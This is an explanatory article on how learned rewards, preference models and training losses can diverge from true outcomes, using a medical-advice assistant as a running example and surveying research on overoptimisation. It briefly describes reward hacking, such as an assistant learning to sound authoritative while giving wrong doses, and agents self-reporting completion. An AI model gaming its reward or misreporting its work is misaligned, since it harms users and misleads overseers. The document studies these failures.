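# When an AI System's Success Is Scored by Its Own Learned Objective

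## What a learned score measures, and in what units

Developers train most current AI systems by optimisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the system's internal parameters to raise or lower a number. For a language model, the number may be its error in predicting text or a score that a second model gives its answers. Developers often cite the same number, or a closely related one, as evidence that the system works. The people the system serves care about something else, such as whether a patient got the right treatment. How far the number can diverge from what those people care about is a central problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

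Suppose a public health service puts an assistant that answers medical questions on its website. The health service is the *principal*, the person or organisation whose goals the system should serve. The *policy* is the trained assistant, seen as a rule that turns each question into an answer (strictly, into probabilities over possible answers). The *true reward* is how well an answer serves the principal, whether or not anyone can measure it. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish toddler, the true reward depends on the dose the child swallows, and the health service usually won't find out what that dose was.

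Nobody can compute the true reward during training, so developers build a stand-in. They show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and fit a function, called the *learned reward*, to those choices. A *proxy score* is any numerical measure of success that comes from the learned reward, the training loss or the model's own judgement.

*Regret* is the true reward of a good comparison policy minus the true reward of the policy the developers obtained. Suppose the true reward for an answer is 1 if the patient ends up doing the medically right thing and 0 otherwise. If a telephone line with experienced nurses would average 0.93 and the assistant averages 0.85, the regret is 0.08, or eight patients in every hundred. Regret is measured in the principal's own units, but the learned reward is not, because it is learned from people's choices between texts. Those choices carry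 information about accuracy, with errors. *But it sounded confident*, a study of how users respond to medical advice from a chatbot, found that participants often but not always recognised inaccurate advice as incorrect. They also tended to perceive the chatbot as confident whether its wording was confident or tentative.

### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in two steps. Give every answer a positive strength p, and let the chance that a labeller picks A over B be p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). Then write each strength as an exponential, p = exp(r), so that the score r can be any number. The result is:

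P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

In a reward model, r is a neural network, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a question and answer together. For each recorded pair of answers, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the labeller's choice. The loss is about 0.13 if the network scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

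The formula also fixes the units. One point is one unit of log odds, so a gap of 2 corresponds to odds of roughly 7.4 to 1. At a gap of 0, labellers split evenly. They choose A about 73% of the time at a gap of 1, about 88% at 2, about 95% at 3 and about 99.3% at 5. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, also describes the difference in rewards as the log odds that a human labeller will prefer one response. Its labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If all their pairs had been equally hard, that rate would correspond to a typical gap of about 1.6, so a gap of 5 is large.

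Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that produces the randomness in the formula. Every answer has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between the biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution. (A Gaussian distribution gives the slightly different Thurstone model.) Under these assumptions, the score is measured in units of disagreement among annotators. If the health service hired a team whose biases were twice as large, every gap between scores would shrink by half, even though the answers and their effects on patients were unchanged.

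The 88% is also a prediction, since people rarely measure the actual percentage for a particular pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard that compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, with over 26,000 matches per model on average. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, an annotator compares each answer with only one other answer, once, so the network has to score an answer using what it learned from other texts.

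Developers can still check such predictions across many pairs of answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, grouped pairs by their score gap and counted how often people had chosen the higher-scored answer. For a model trained only on helpfulness data, the counts followed the Bradley–Terry curve closely. For a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, the predictions were slightly under-confident. The paper also converts the scores into Elo points, the scale used in chess, at about 174 Elo points per point of reward. The counts are good evidence that score gaps predict people's choices as the formula implies, for answers like those in the training data. However, the paper reports significant failures at the much higher scores that optimisation later reached.

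### The missing zero

The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a question changes neither the predictions nor the training loss, so the level of the score is a convention. For example, OpenAI's team shifted its reward model's scores before reinforcement learning began so that answers written by its labellers averaged 0. A report that an assistant "reached a reward of 4.1" can't be interpreted without knowing what scores 0.

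Labellers normally compare answers to the same question, so each question can have its own offset rather than sharing a single constant. The paracetamol question could have an offset of +100 and a question about sunburn an offset of −30. These offsets cancel when the system picks the best of several answers to one question, or when a developer compares two policies' average scores on the same set of questions. They can distort the results when somebody pools scores across questions, for example to keep the best-scoring 30% of a dataset for further training.

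*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested that case. Six reward models scored answers to 378 prompts, and the researchers kept the top 30%. The kept answers averaged between 3.20 and 3.33 on a human helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but the answers kept afterward were less helpful by 0.07 to 0.33 points, so the raw levels carried some useful information about which prompts had good answers. Three of the six models had trained on ratings, which do have a level, but the largest drop was for a model trained on pairs. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't guarantee such information, so a developer who relies on it has to test for it.

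### Consistency of choice and size of stakes

A more serious limit is that a gap measures how consistently people choose one answer over another, not how much better that answer is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two comparisons. In the first, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Labellers would pick the better answer almost every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign both improvements the same gap.

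Suppose a typo and a dangerous dose each lower the learned reward by 5. If an update to the health service's assistant fixes two typos and introduces one dangerous dose, the total learned reward changes by 5 + 5 − 5 = +5, so the assistant has improved according to the proxy score.

To choose among answers to a single question, a reward model only has to put them in the right order. Sun and colleagues argue that this is all a reward model needs to do, since its job is to identify the good answer. But one network answers all the questions, and its capacity and training are limited, so improving its answer to one question can worsen its answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum observed this in a run of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts they tracked it ended higher than it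 began. They also prove that no algorithm that sees only better-or-worse comparisons can select the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of attainable models, because the comparisons don't show how to trade one question against another.

Developers have known for years that binary comparisons discard the strength of a preference. In 2022, Anthropic asked crowdworkers how strong their preferences were, but treated all the comparisons it kept as binary and gave them equal weight. Its paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says there is "no good reason" to use the score directly as the reward, and suggests that penalising bad behaviour more strongly might work better. According to Lambert, Meta added a margin to the loss for Llama 2 so that strong preferences would produce larger gaps, then dropped it for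 Llama 3 after the benefit diminished with scale. Kaufmann (2025), in *ResponseRank*, infers the strength of a preference from how quickly people answer and how far annotators agree, but warns that both signals are noisy and confounded. Agreement also seems a poor guide to stakes, since annotators can all agree about something as minor as a typo.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked labellers how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to swap the worse answer for the better one. They collected over 25,000 such judgements, each of which took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The first model had some advantage, because it trained on the kind of label used in the test. The labellers also never had to pay the amounts they stated. Even so, the result is hard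 to reconcile with the idea that choices already reveal how strong preferences are. It doesn't show whether a crowdworker's price for a safer dose matches the dose's value to the patient.

Ordinary test scores have the same gap, because accuracy counts every error equally. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each wrong answer its own penalty L, each needless refusal a penalty C, and each correct answer a credit of 1. A model that is right with probability p should answer only if p is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). When C is 2, the model needs to be at least 50% confident if L is 5, and 94% confident if L is 50. Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 each answered between 60% and 61% of the answerable questions correctly, but they scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.75 on the benchmark's utility scale, which runs from 0 to 1. They differed partly because of how often each declined questions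 that have no answer. The penalties are also somewhat suspect, because the researchers derived them by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to language models' judgements of which failures would matter most and least.

### Three questions behind one number

A single reported score tends to blur three questions:

- **Fit:** did the model fit its data? For the health service's reward model, this asks whether it predicts labellers' choices on pairs it has not seen.
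- **Score:** did the policy do well on the fitted objective? This asks whether the assistant's answers now get a higher learned reward.
- **Outcome:** did the principal get what they wanted? This asks about doses, hospital visits and recoveries.

A learned reward can fit labellers' choices very well and still lead to bad outcomes. Suppose labellers skim and lean towards answers in a familiar format. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores can represent this habit well, and that the fitted reward then includes it. Where the habit outweighs the difference in quality that labellers noticed, the worse answer gets the higher score. Conversely, a policy that optimises a flawed reward badly may serve patients better than one that optimises it well. The labels also come from people other than the patients. *Training language models to follow instructions with human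 feedback* acknowledges that its labellers did not write the prompts, so their reading of a prompt could differ from what the user intended.

Each stage of a modern training pipeline produces its own number, so the numbers are easy to confuse. In the table, the *reference policy* is the policy before optimisation, and a *judge* is a language model that developers prompt to grade outputs.

| Stage | Score | Who or what computes it | What developers take it to show |
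|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example answers | Prediction loss: how little probability the model gave to the example text | The training program, from the model's own probabilities | The model answers as the demonstrators would |
| Reward modelling | Bradley–Terry loss, or the share of unseen pairs in the right order | The training program, from labellers' choices | The learned reward reflects what people prefer |
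| Reinforcement learning | Average learned reward, usually minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy; in mathematics and coding, often the pass rate on an automatic check | The reward model or a checking program | The policy's answers have improved |
| Self-training | Agreement among the model's own answers, or its confidence in them | The policy itself | The answers are more often correct |
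| Model grading | A grade, or a pick between two answers | A judge, sometimes closely related to the policy | A careful person would rate the work well |
| Agent reports | A statement that the task is complete | The agent that did the task | The task is complete |

Only the automatic check in the reinforcement-learning row tests the result itself, and it covers only what its programmer thought to check.

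Such numbers are subject to *Goodhart's law*, the general warning that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In training, this takes the form of *reward hacking*. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define it as optimisation that systematically shifts probability towards outputs with a high proxy reward while lowering the true reward. An example would be an assistant that learns to sound authoritative when it gives the wrong doses.

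The danger grows as the policy moves toward outputs the labellers never saw, so researchers track how far it has moved, using two measures. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler) is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average of that ratio itself, minus 1, so it is much more sensitive to outputs that used to be rare. If the assistant has two possible answers to a question and training raises the probability of one from 1% to 50%, the KL divergence is about 1.6 and the chi-squared divergence about 24. The choice between them matters for determining when a proxy score bounds the principal's loss.

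Reinforcement learning commonly subtracts a penalty from the learned reward, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The policy that maximises this penalised objective multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by exp(gap/β), where the gap is A's score minus B's. With β at 1, a gap of 5 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about 148. If the typo and the dangerous dose have the same gap, training suppresses both by the same factor.

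## What a low training loss or an accurate reward model shows

The imitation loss has the firmest link to the true reward of any score that a training pipeline produces. Suppose the health service trains its assistant to copy the nurses on the telephone line. If the assistant did exactly what the nurses do in every situation, its regret against them would be zero, whatever the true reward is. How much a low but nonzero loss shows depends on how much regret a small copying error allows.

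### How a small copying error grows

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a learned policy can do than its demonstrator on a task of T steps. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and e is the chance, averaged over the steps, that the policy departs from the demonstrator's action in situations the demonstrator reached, then the policy's expected total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²e. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001 per step, the bound is 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10 cost units, out of a possible 100. If errors did not compound and each added one cost unit, the added cost would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

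The bound is so much larger because e covers only situations the demonstrator encountered. After one mistake, the policy may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, and e puts no limit on what the policy does there. In the worst case, all the error is on the first step, with a 10% chance of a mistake there and none afterwards, so the average over 100 steps is still 0.001. If that mistake ruins the whole task, the expected cost is 10% of 100, which is 10.

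*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) shows when the growth is only linear. Suppose a single mistake adds at most u to the demonstrator's cost of finishing the task from that point, and e is the policy's error in the situations it gets into itself. The total added cost is then at most uTe, which is 0.5 in the example if u is 5. The paper's algorithm, DAgger, collects data from those situations by running the policy and recording what the demonstrator would do in them. It then adds those answers to the training data.

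That still requires a demonstrator on call. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that recorded demonstrations can be enough if the policy trains on the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to each of the demonstrator's actions. Language models train on the same loss when they learn to predict text. The proof works with the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in an episode. Until the first departure the two follow the same path, so this chance is the same in the demonstrator's episodes as in the policy's, and no extra factor of T enters. A departure costs at most R, the range of the total reward. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, the result is:

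regret ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, N is the number of policies that training could choose among, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If R is 1, N is a billion, n is 10,000 and δ is 5%, the regret is below about 0.02, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

The bound is independent of the number of steps, T, only if the maximum total reward, R, stays fixed as tasks get longer and the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. If each step can earn a full unit of reward, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T. If the demonstrator's choices vary at random, as a nurse's wording does, halving the worst-case regret takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

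Both analyses bound how much worse the assistant can do than the demonstrator. Neither requires the demonstrator to be good, so an assistant that faithfully copies careless nurses will be as careless as they are. Foster and colleagues' formula requires one of the candidate policies to match the demonstrator exactly, which fails if the nurses respond to a worried tone of voice and the assistant sees only a transcript. Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds in that case, but the mismatch keeps e from becoming small.

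*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when no candidate model matches the data distribution, the output of a model trained with log loss again gets worse with length. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, reply that this depends on how error is measured. They use the KL divergence between whole sequences, which is what the log loss targets. By that measure, the trained model's error is within a constant factor of the best candidate's at any length, plus a term for limited data that grows with length. The constant factor doesn't stop the total error from growing, because the divergence of a sequence is the sum of the divergences at each step, and a model that is slightly wrong at every step adds to that sum as the sequence gets longer.

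Xu and colleagues also use Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to connect the divergence to reward. If a policy's log loss per episode exceeds the demonstrator's own unpredictability by k, its regret is at most R√(k/2). With R at 1, an excess of 0.02 guarantees regret of at most 0.1. Over an answer of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), that is an average excess of 0.00004 per token. A developer who trains on human text can't easily measure the excess, because the reported loss also includes the unpredictability of the people who wrote the text, and nobody knows how large that is.

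A robot policy can have a low loss and still fail at its task. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four types of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a small arm putting a ball in a basket. Cowling then compared the errors of 82 saved policies on 25 unseen demonstrations with the results of 930 attempts on the real arm. The type of policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of its attempts the arm never left its rest position.

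The demonstrations for that policy began with a moment of stillness. A policy that predicts "stay still" is right on nearly all of those frames and wrong only when the demonstrator starts to move, but that mistake makes the whole task fail, much as in Ross and Bagnell's worst case. When Cowling cut the idle start from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 to 34 in 70. Training loss was a misleading guide to how much data to use, because policies trained on 12 demonstrations fitted them almost perfectly but did worst on the arm.

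Cowling scored different types over different numbers of future steps, which makes the ranking between them less clear. But two types scored the same way had nearly equal errors after 200 demonstrations, 4.98 and 5.11, yet succeeded in 38% and 73% of attempts. Most of that difference came from whether the arm started moving. For the less successful type, error predicted success well once the arm was moving. The tests covered one task on one cheap arm, in dimmer light than the demonstrations, so the exact figures may not hold in other settings.

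### Accuracy on held-out preferences

For many of the tasks people give an assistant, developers have no demonstrator good enough to copy. They use a reward model instead, and usually judge it by its *ranking accuracy*, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred answer above the other. Ranking accuracy alone doesn't bound regret, because a model that orders 95% of pairs correctly may make its errors on exactly the answers that optimisation will select. Researchers have therefore run experiments to test how ranking accuracy relates to regret.

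In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the *gold reward*, the trusted score that an experiment uses in place of the true reward, while the other nine served as flawed stand-ins for it. For each of the 90 pairings, they optimised a language model against the stand-in and compared the gain in gold reward with the gain from optimising the gold reward directly.

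They optimised against the reward models in two ways. *Best-of-N sampling* draws N answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy itself. The rank correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, but policies optimised against equally accurate models could still perform very differently. For PPO, accuracy was more informative when the test pairs compared top answers with middling ones, probably because PPO pushes the policy towards the top of the range. Random label flips are also a fairly mild kind of error. Human mistakes tend to be biased, for example towards familiar formats, and a policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias more easily than noise.

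Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested which reward model metrics predict how people judge the chatbots trained with those reward models. They computed 12 metrics in 12 domains for a range of reward models, then used nine of the models to train separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies' answers. Plain accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the votes better than any other metric, while a reward model's skill at ranking 20 chatbots overall had almost no predictive value. Accuracy predicted the votes even better, with a correlation of 0.80, when the researchers used each reward model's weaker categories instead of its average. That would make sense if training exploits whatever a reward model is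 worst at.

However, a correlation of 0.80 among only nine models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95, and this was the best of many versions the researchers tried.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested far more reward models. In most of their benchmark, a reward model has to find the one good answer among four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance when each model picked the best of 16 answers to questions from other tests. But when the researchers used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark led to about the same performance. Some of the top scorers led to much worse performance because their developers had built them from a different parent model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should copy the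 recipe of a leading reward model instead of downloading the model.

The link between a reward model's accuracy and the results of training with it is weakest in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026). They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the gold reward. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Training moves away from answers scored below the policy's average, so they also tried ignoring errors that involved only those answers. This usually improved the correlation, but it remained below 0.4.

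Other work from 2026 is more favourable. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, reports a much higher correlation with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks. *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong correlation between reward accuracy and reinforcement-learning results on simulated robot tasks. It measured accuracy as the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. Unlike ranking accuracy, this measure penalises a model for bunching its scores together, which may explain part of the disagreement.

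### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* why the spacing of scores matters. Reinforcement learning of this kind samples answers from the policy and raises or lowers the probability of each according to how far its score is above or below the average. Suppose the assistant gives the right paracetamol dose half the time and a wrong one half the time, and a reward model scores these answers 0.505 and 0.495. The order is correct, but each score is only 0.005 from the average, so the policy barely changes. Another reward model that scores them 1 and 0 gives a training signal 100 times as strong. It may misrank hundreds of other answers, but this does little harm as long as the assistant almost never gives them.

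*Reward variance* is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, over the policy's own answers to a prompt. It is 0.000025 for the first reward model and 0.25 for the second. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model can have a variance close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that low variance makes the training objective flat around the starting policy, with a small slope that can't steepen quickly. The time needed to raise the expected true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance multiplies this lower bound by ten. They also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong.

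Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix the paracetamol example, and Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But rescaling doesn't help when a model's scores vary widely across answers the policy rarely gives and are close together for the answers it gives often.

They also tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, again using another reward model as the gold reward. They trained five ordinary reward models and made a sixth with perfect accuracy by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. The sixth had a variance of 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and it raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the ordinary models raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself. After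 one pass, the correlation with the gain in gold reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them deliberately built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy deserves little weight.

A reward model still needs to be accurate. When the team repeated the experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance one produced the largest rise in that model's own score, but not in the gold reward, because the model was inaccurate. Training long enough on a learned reward can also lower the true reward. The best reward model differed between policies, because variance depends on which answers a policy tends to give. A leaderboard that ranks reward models without reference to a policy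 can't capture this difference.

Best-of-N sampling avoids the problem because it picks the response with the highest reward, whether the scores are 0.505 and 0.495 or 1 and 0. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both found accuracy more informative for best-of-N than for PPO.

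Shang and colleagues also prove that some reward errors help. Suppose the correct dose for the child's weight has a true reward of 1, "ask a pharmacist" has 0.8, and everything else has −1. The assistant starts out giving the correct dose 0.1% of the time and the referral 10% of the time. Training pushes it towards each answer in proportion to the answer's probability times how far its reward is above the average. This push is about 89 times as strong for the referral, so the assistant moves to the referral first. Once nearly all its answers are referrals, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the push towards the correct dose is very weak. A reward model that wrongly scored the referral at −1 would move the assistant straight to the correct dose.

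The proof covers simplified policies, but the team saw a similar effect in a real language model that had to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier to satisfy at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while a reward for full success could lead it to learn both. In other cases partial credit worked better.

### Direct preference optimisation

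Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, treats the policy as if it contained a reward:

implied reward of an answer = β × ln(new probability / reference probability)

The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with this quantity as the score. Developers can also use this quantity to compute ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implied reward. The loss and the accuracy both depend on how the probabilities have changed relative to the reference policy, but the answers patients see are sampled from the probabilities themselves. In the table, labellers preferred the right dose to the wrong one, and β is 0.1.

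| | Probability of right dose | Probability of wrong dose | DPO loss | Implied reward in the right order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 10% | 0.69 | Tied |
| Policy A | 0.5% | 5% | 0.58 | Yes |
| Policy B | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.41 | Yes |

Policy A has a lower loss than the reference policy and perfect ranking accuracy on this pair, but it still gives the wrong dose ten times as often as the right one. Policy B has the lowest loss, but it gives the right dose only a tenth as often as the reference policy. Nearly all its answers are outside the pair. They may be better or worse than the two in the pair, but the loss doesn't measure this, because standard DPO trains on a fixed set of answers and never samples from the policy during training.

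A policy can therefore have a low training loss without winning more votes for what it writes. Frick and colleagues trained nine policies with DPO on the same prompts, each with preferences from a different reward model. On the Arena's rating scale, the best policy scored 1216, against 1178 for the model they all started from. Four others scored between 1172 and 1176, which is no detectable improvement on that model.

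## Reward-model scores as optimisation proceeds

Ranking accuracy describes a reward model before anyone optimises against it. Once optimisation starts, developers usually watch the policy's average learned reward, which almost always rises. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the true reward usually rises too for a while, then often starts to fall. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which more optimisation raises the learned reward but lowers the true reward.

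With best-of-N sampling, the average proxy score can't fall as N grows, because each extra candidate either leaves the selected answer in place or replaces it with one that scores higher. This would be true even if the reward model assigned random scores.

### The standard experiment

To detect overoptimisation, researchers need a trusted score at every stage of the process, and collecting enough human judgements for that is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. Their procedure has since become standard:

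1. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring answer counted as the preferred one.
2. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.
3. They optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO.
4. They plotted both scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

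For best-of-N, the divergence follows from N alone: it is ln N − (N − 1)/N. That gives 0.19 for the best of 2, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

best-of-N: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ for each method and proxy. Roughly, α is how much gold reward the first steps away from the starting policy bring, and β is how fast the returns deteriorate. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

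The best-of-N curve has slope α − 2βd, so the gold gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The table gives a best-of-N example with made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The example uses an assumed proxy gain of 1.2d, because the proxy scores in the experiments grew roughly in proportion to d.

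| Candidates per question (N) | KL divergence | d | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 4.8 | 0 |

The gold score is the same with 22,000 candidates as with 6, and it is highest somewhere in between. A developer who sees only the proxy score would conclude that going from 6 candidates to 22,000 had tripled the improvement.

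Random error in the proxy doesn't by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Optimisation then selects partly for noise, and the gold gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, equal to the gold score's variance divided by the total variance. If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, half of the apparent improvement is real. In this model, the gold score keeps rising with the proxy score and never peaks, though noise with heavier tails can behave differently. Gao and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to the policy moving outside the range of answers on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length stops helping. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that performance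 depends on the proxy's accuracy among high-quality responses, not on its average error.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and gave no measurable improvement in gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

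### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one and give a theoretical argument for it. In their model, there is a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool suitable. The policy sees the results of M comparisons between responses and then picks a suitable one, while keeping its expected KL divergence from the reference policy within a budget K. Its average gain over the reference policy satisfies:

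gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The first half of the bound, σ√(2K), comes from the divergence budget. The reference policy's picks don't depend on the rewards, so the rewards of those picks follow the normal distribution. To do better, a policy has to shift probability towards high-reward responses, which are rare, and this increases its divergence from the reference policy. By a standard inequality, t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2 for any positive t. Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the bound tightest, gives gain ≤ σ√(2K). This is the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues saw at the start of their best-of-N curves.

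The second half comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The policy has learned nothing about any other response, so picking one yields only the average reward. It can therefore do no better than pick the best compared response that suits the prompt. On average, at most 2pM compared responses suit the prompt, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. The argument would still hold if the labels revealed the exact rewards, so no method of fitting the reward model can beat this limit.

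Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to the bound. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which reveals their complete ranking. A policy that picks from the top of that ranking gains about σ√(2 × min(K, ln(p√(2M)))) when the budget and the dataset are large. Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, this gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. With noisy labels, ranking the responses by the share of comparisons they win gives the same growth rate once there is enough data.

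The divergence K should grow in proportion to ln(pM). A smaller K leaves information in the data unused, while a larger one can't bring further gains. For best-of-N, K is roughly ln N − 1, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies about twice as many candidates. The gains grow very slowly, because doubling the ceiling that the data imposes requires quadrupling ln(pM), for example by raising pM from about 10 suitable compared responses per prompt to about 10,000.

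This advice is more useful for scaling up a known stopping point than for finding one. If M is 300,000 and p is 1%, the logarithm in the upper bound is 8.7, which corresponds to the best of about 16,000 candidates, while the logarithm in the achievable gain is only 2.05, or the best of about 20. In addition, nobody knows p for a real dataset, because it stands in for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others.

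The theory also doesn't explain why the gold score falls. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so the policy's expected proxy and gold scores are equal, and optimising harder never lowers the expected gold score. In practice, the fall depends on how a neural network errs on unfamiliar answers, which the theory doesn't model.

To test the formula, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from the Chatbot Arena website, sampled 600 responses to each and formed 300 comparisons per prompt. They gradually added prompts, raising M from 600 to 300,000. They then ran best-of-N with each trained proxy on 128 new prompts, using up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold gain at any N.

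For the 0.6-billion proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. This is strong evidence that the returns to data diminish steeply. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a line in ln M explained 99.0%, and the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. However, the paper's statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies. When the team drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which flipped about a third of them, the fits explained 95% to 96% of the variation, and ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

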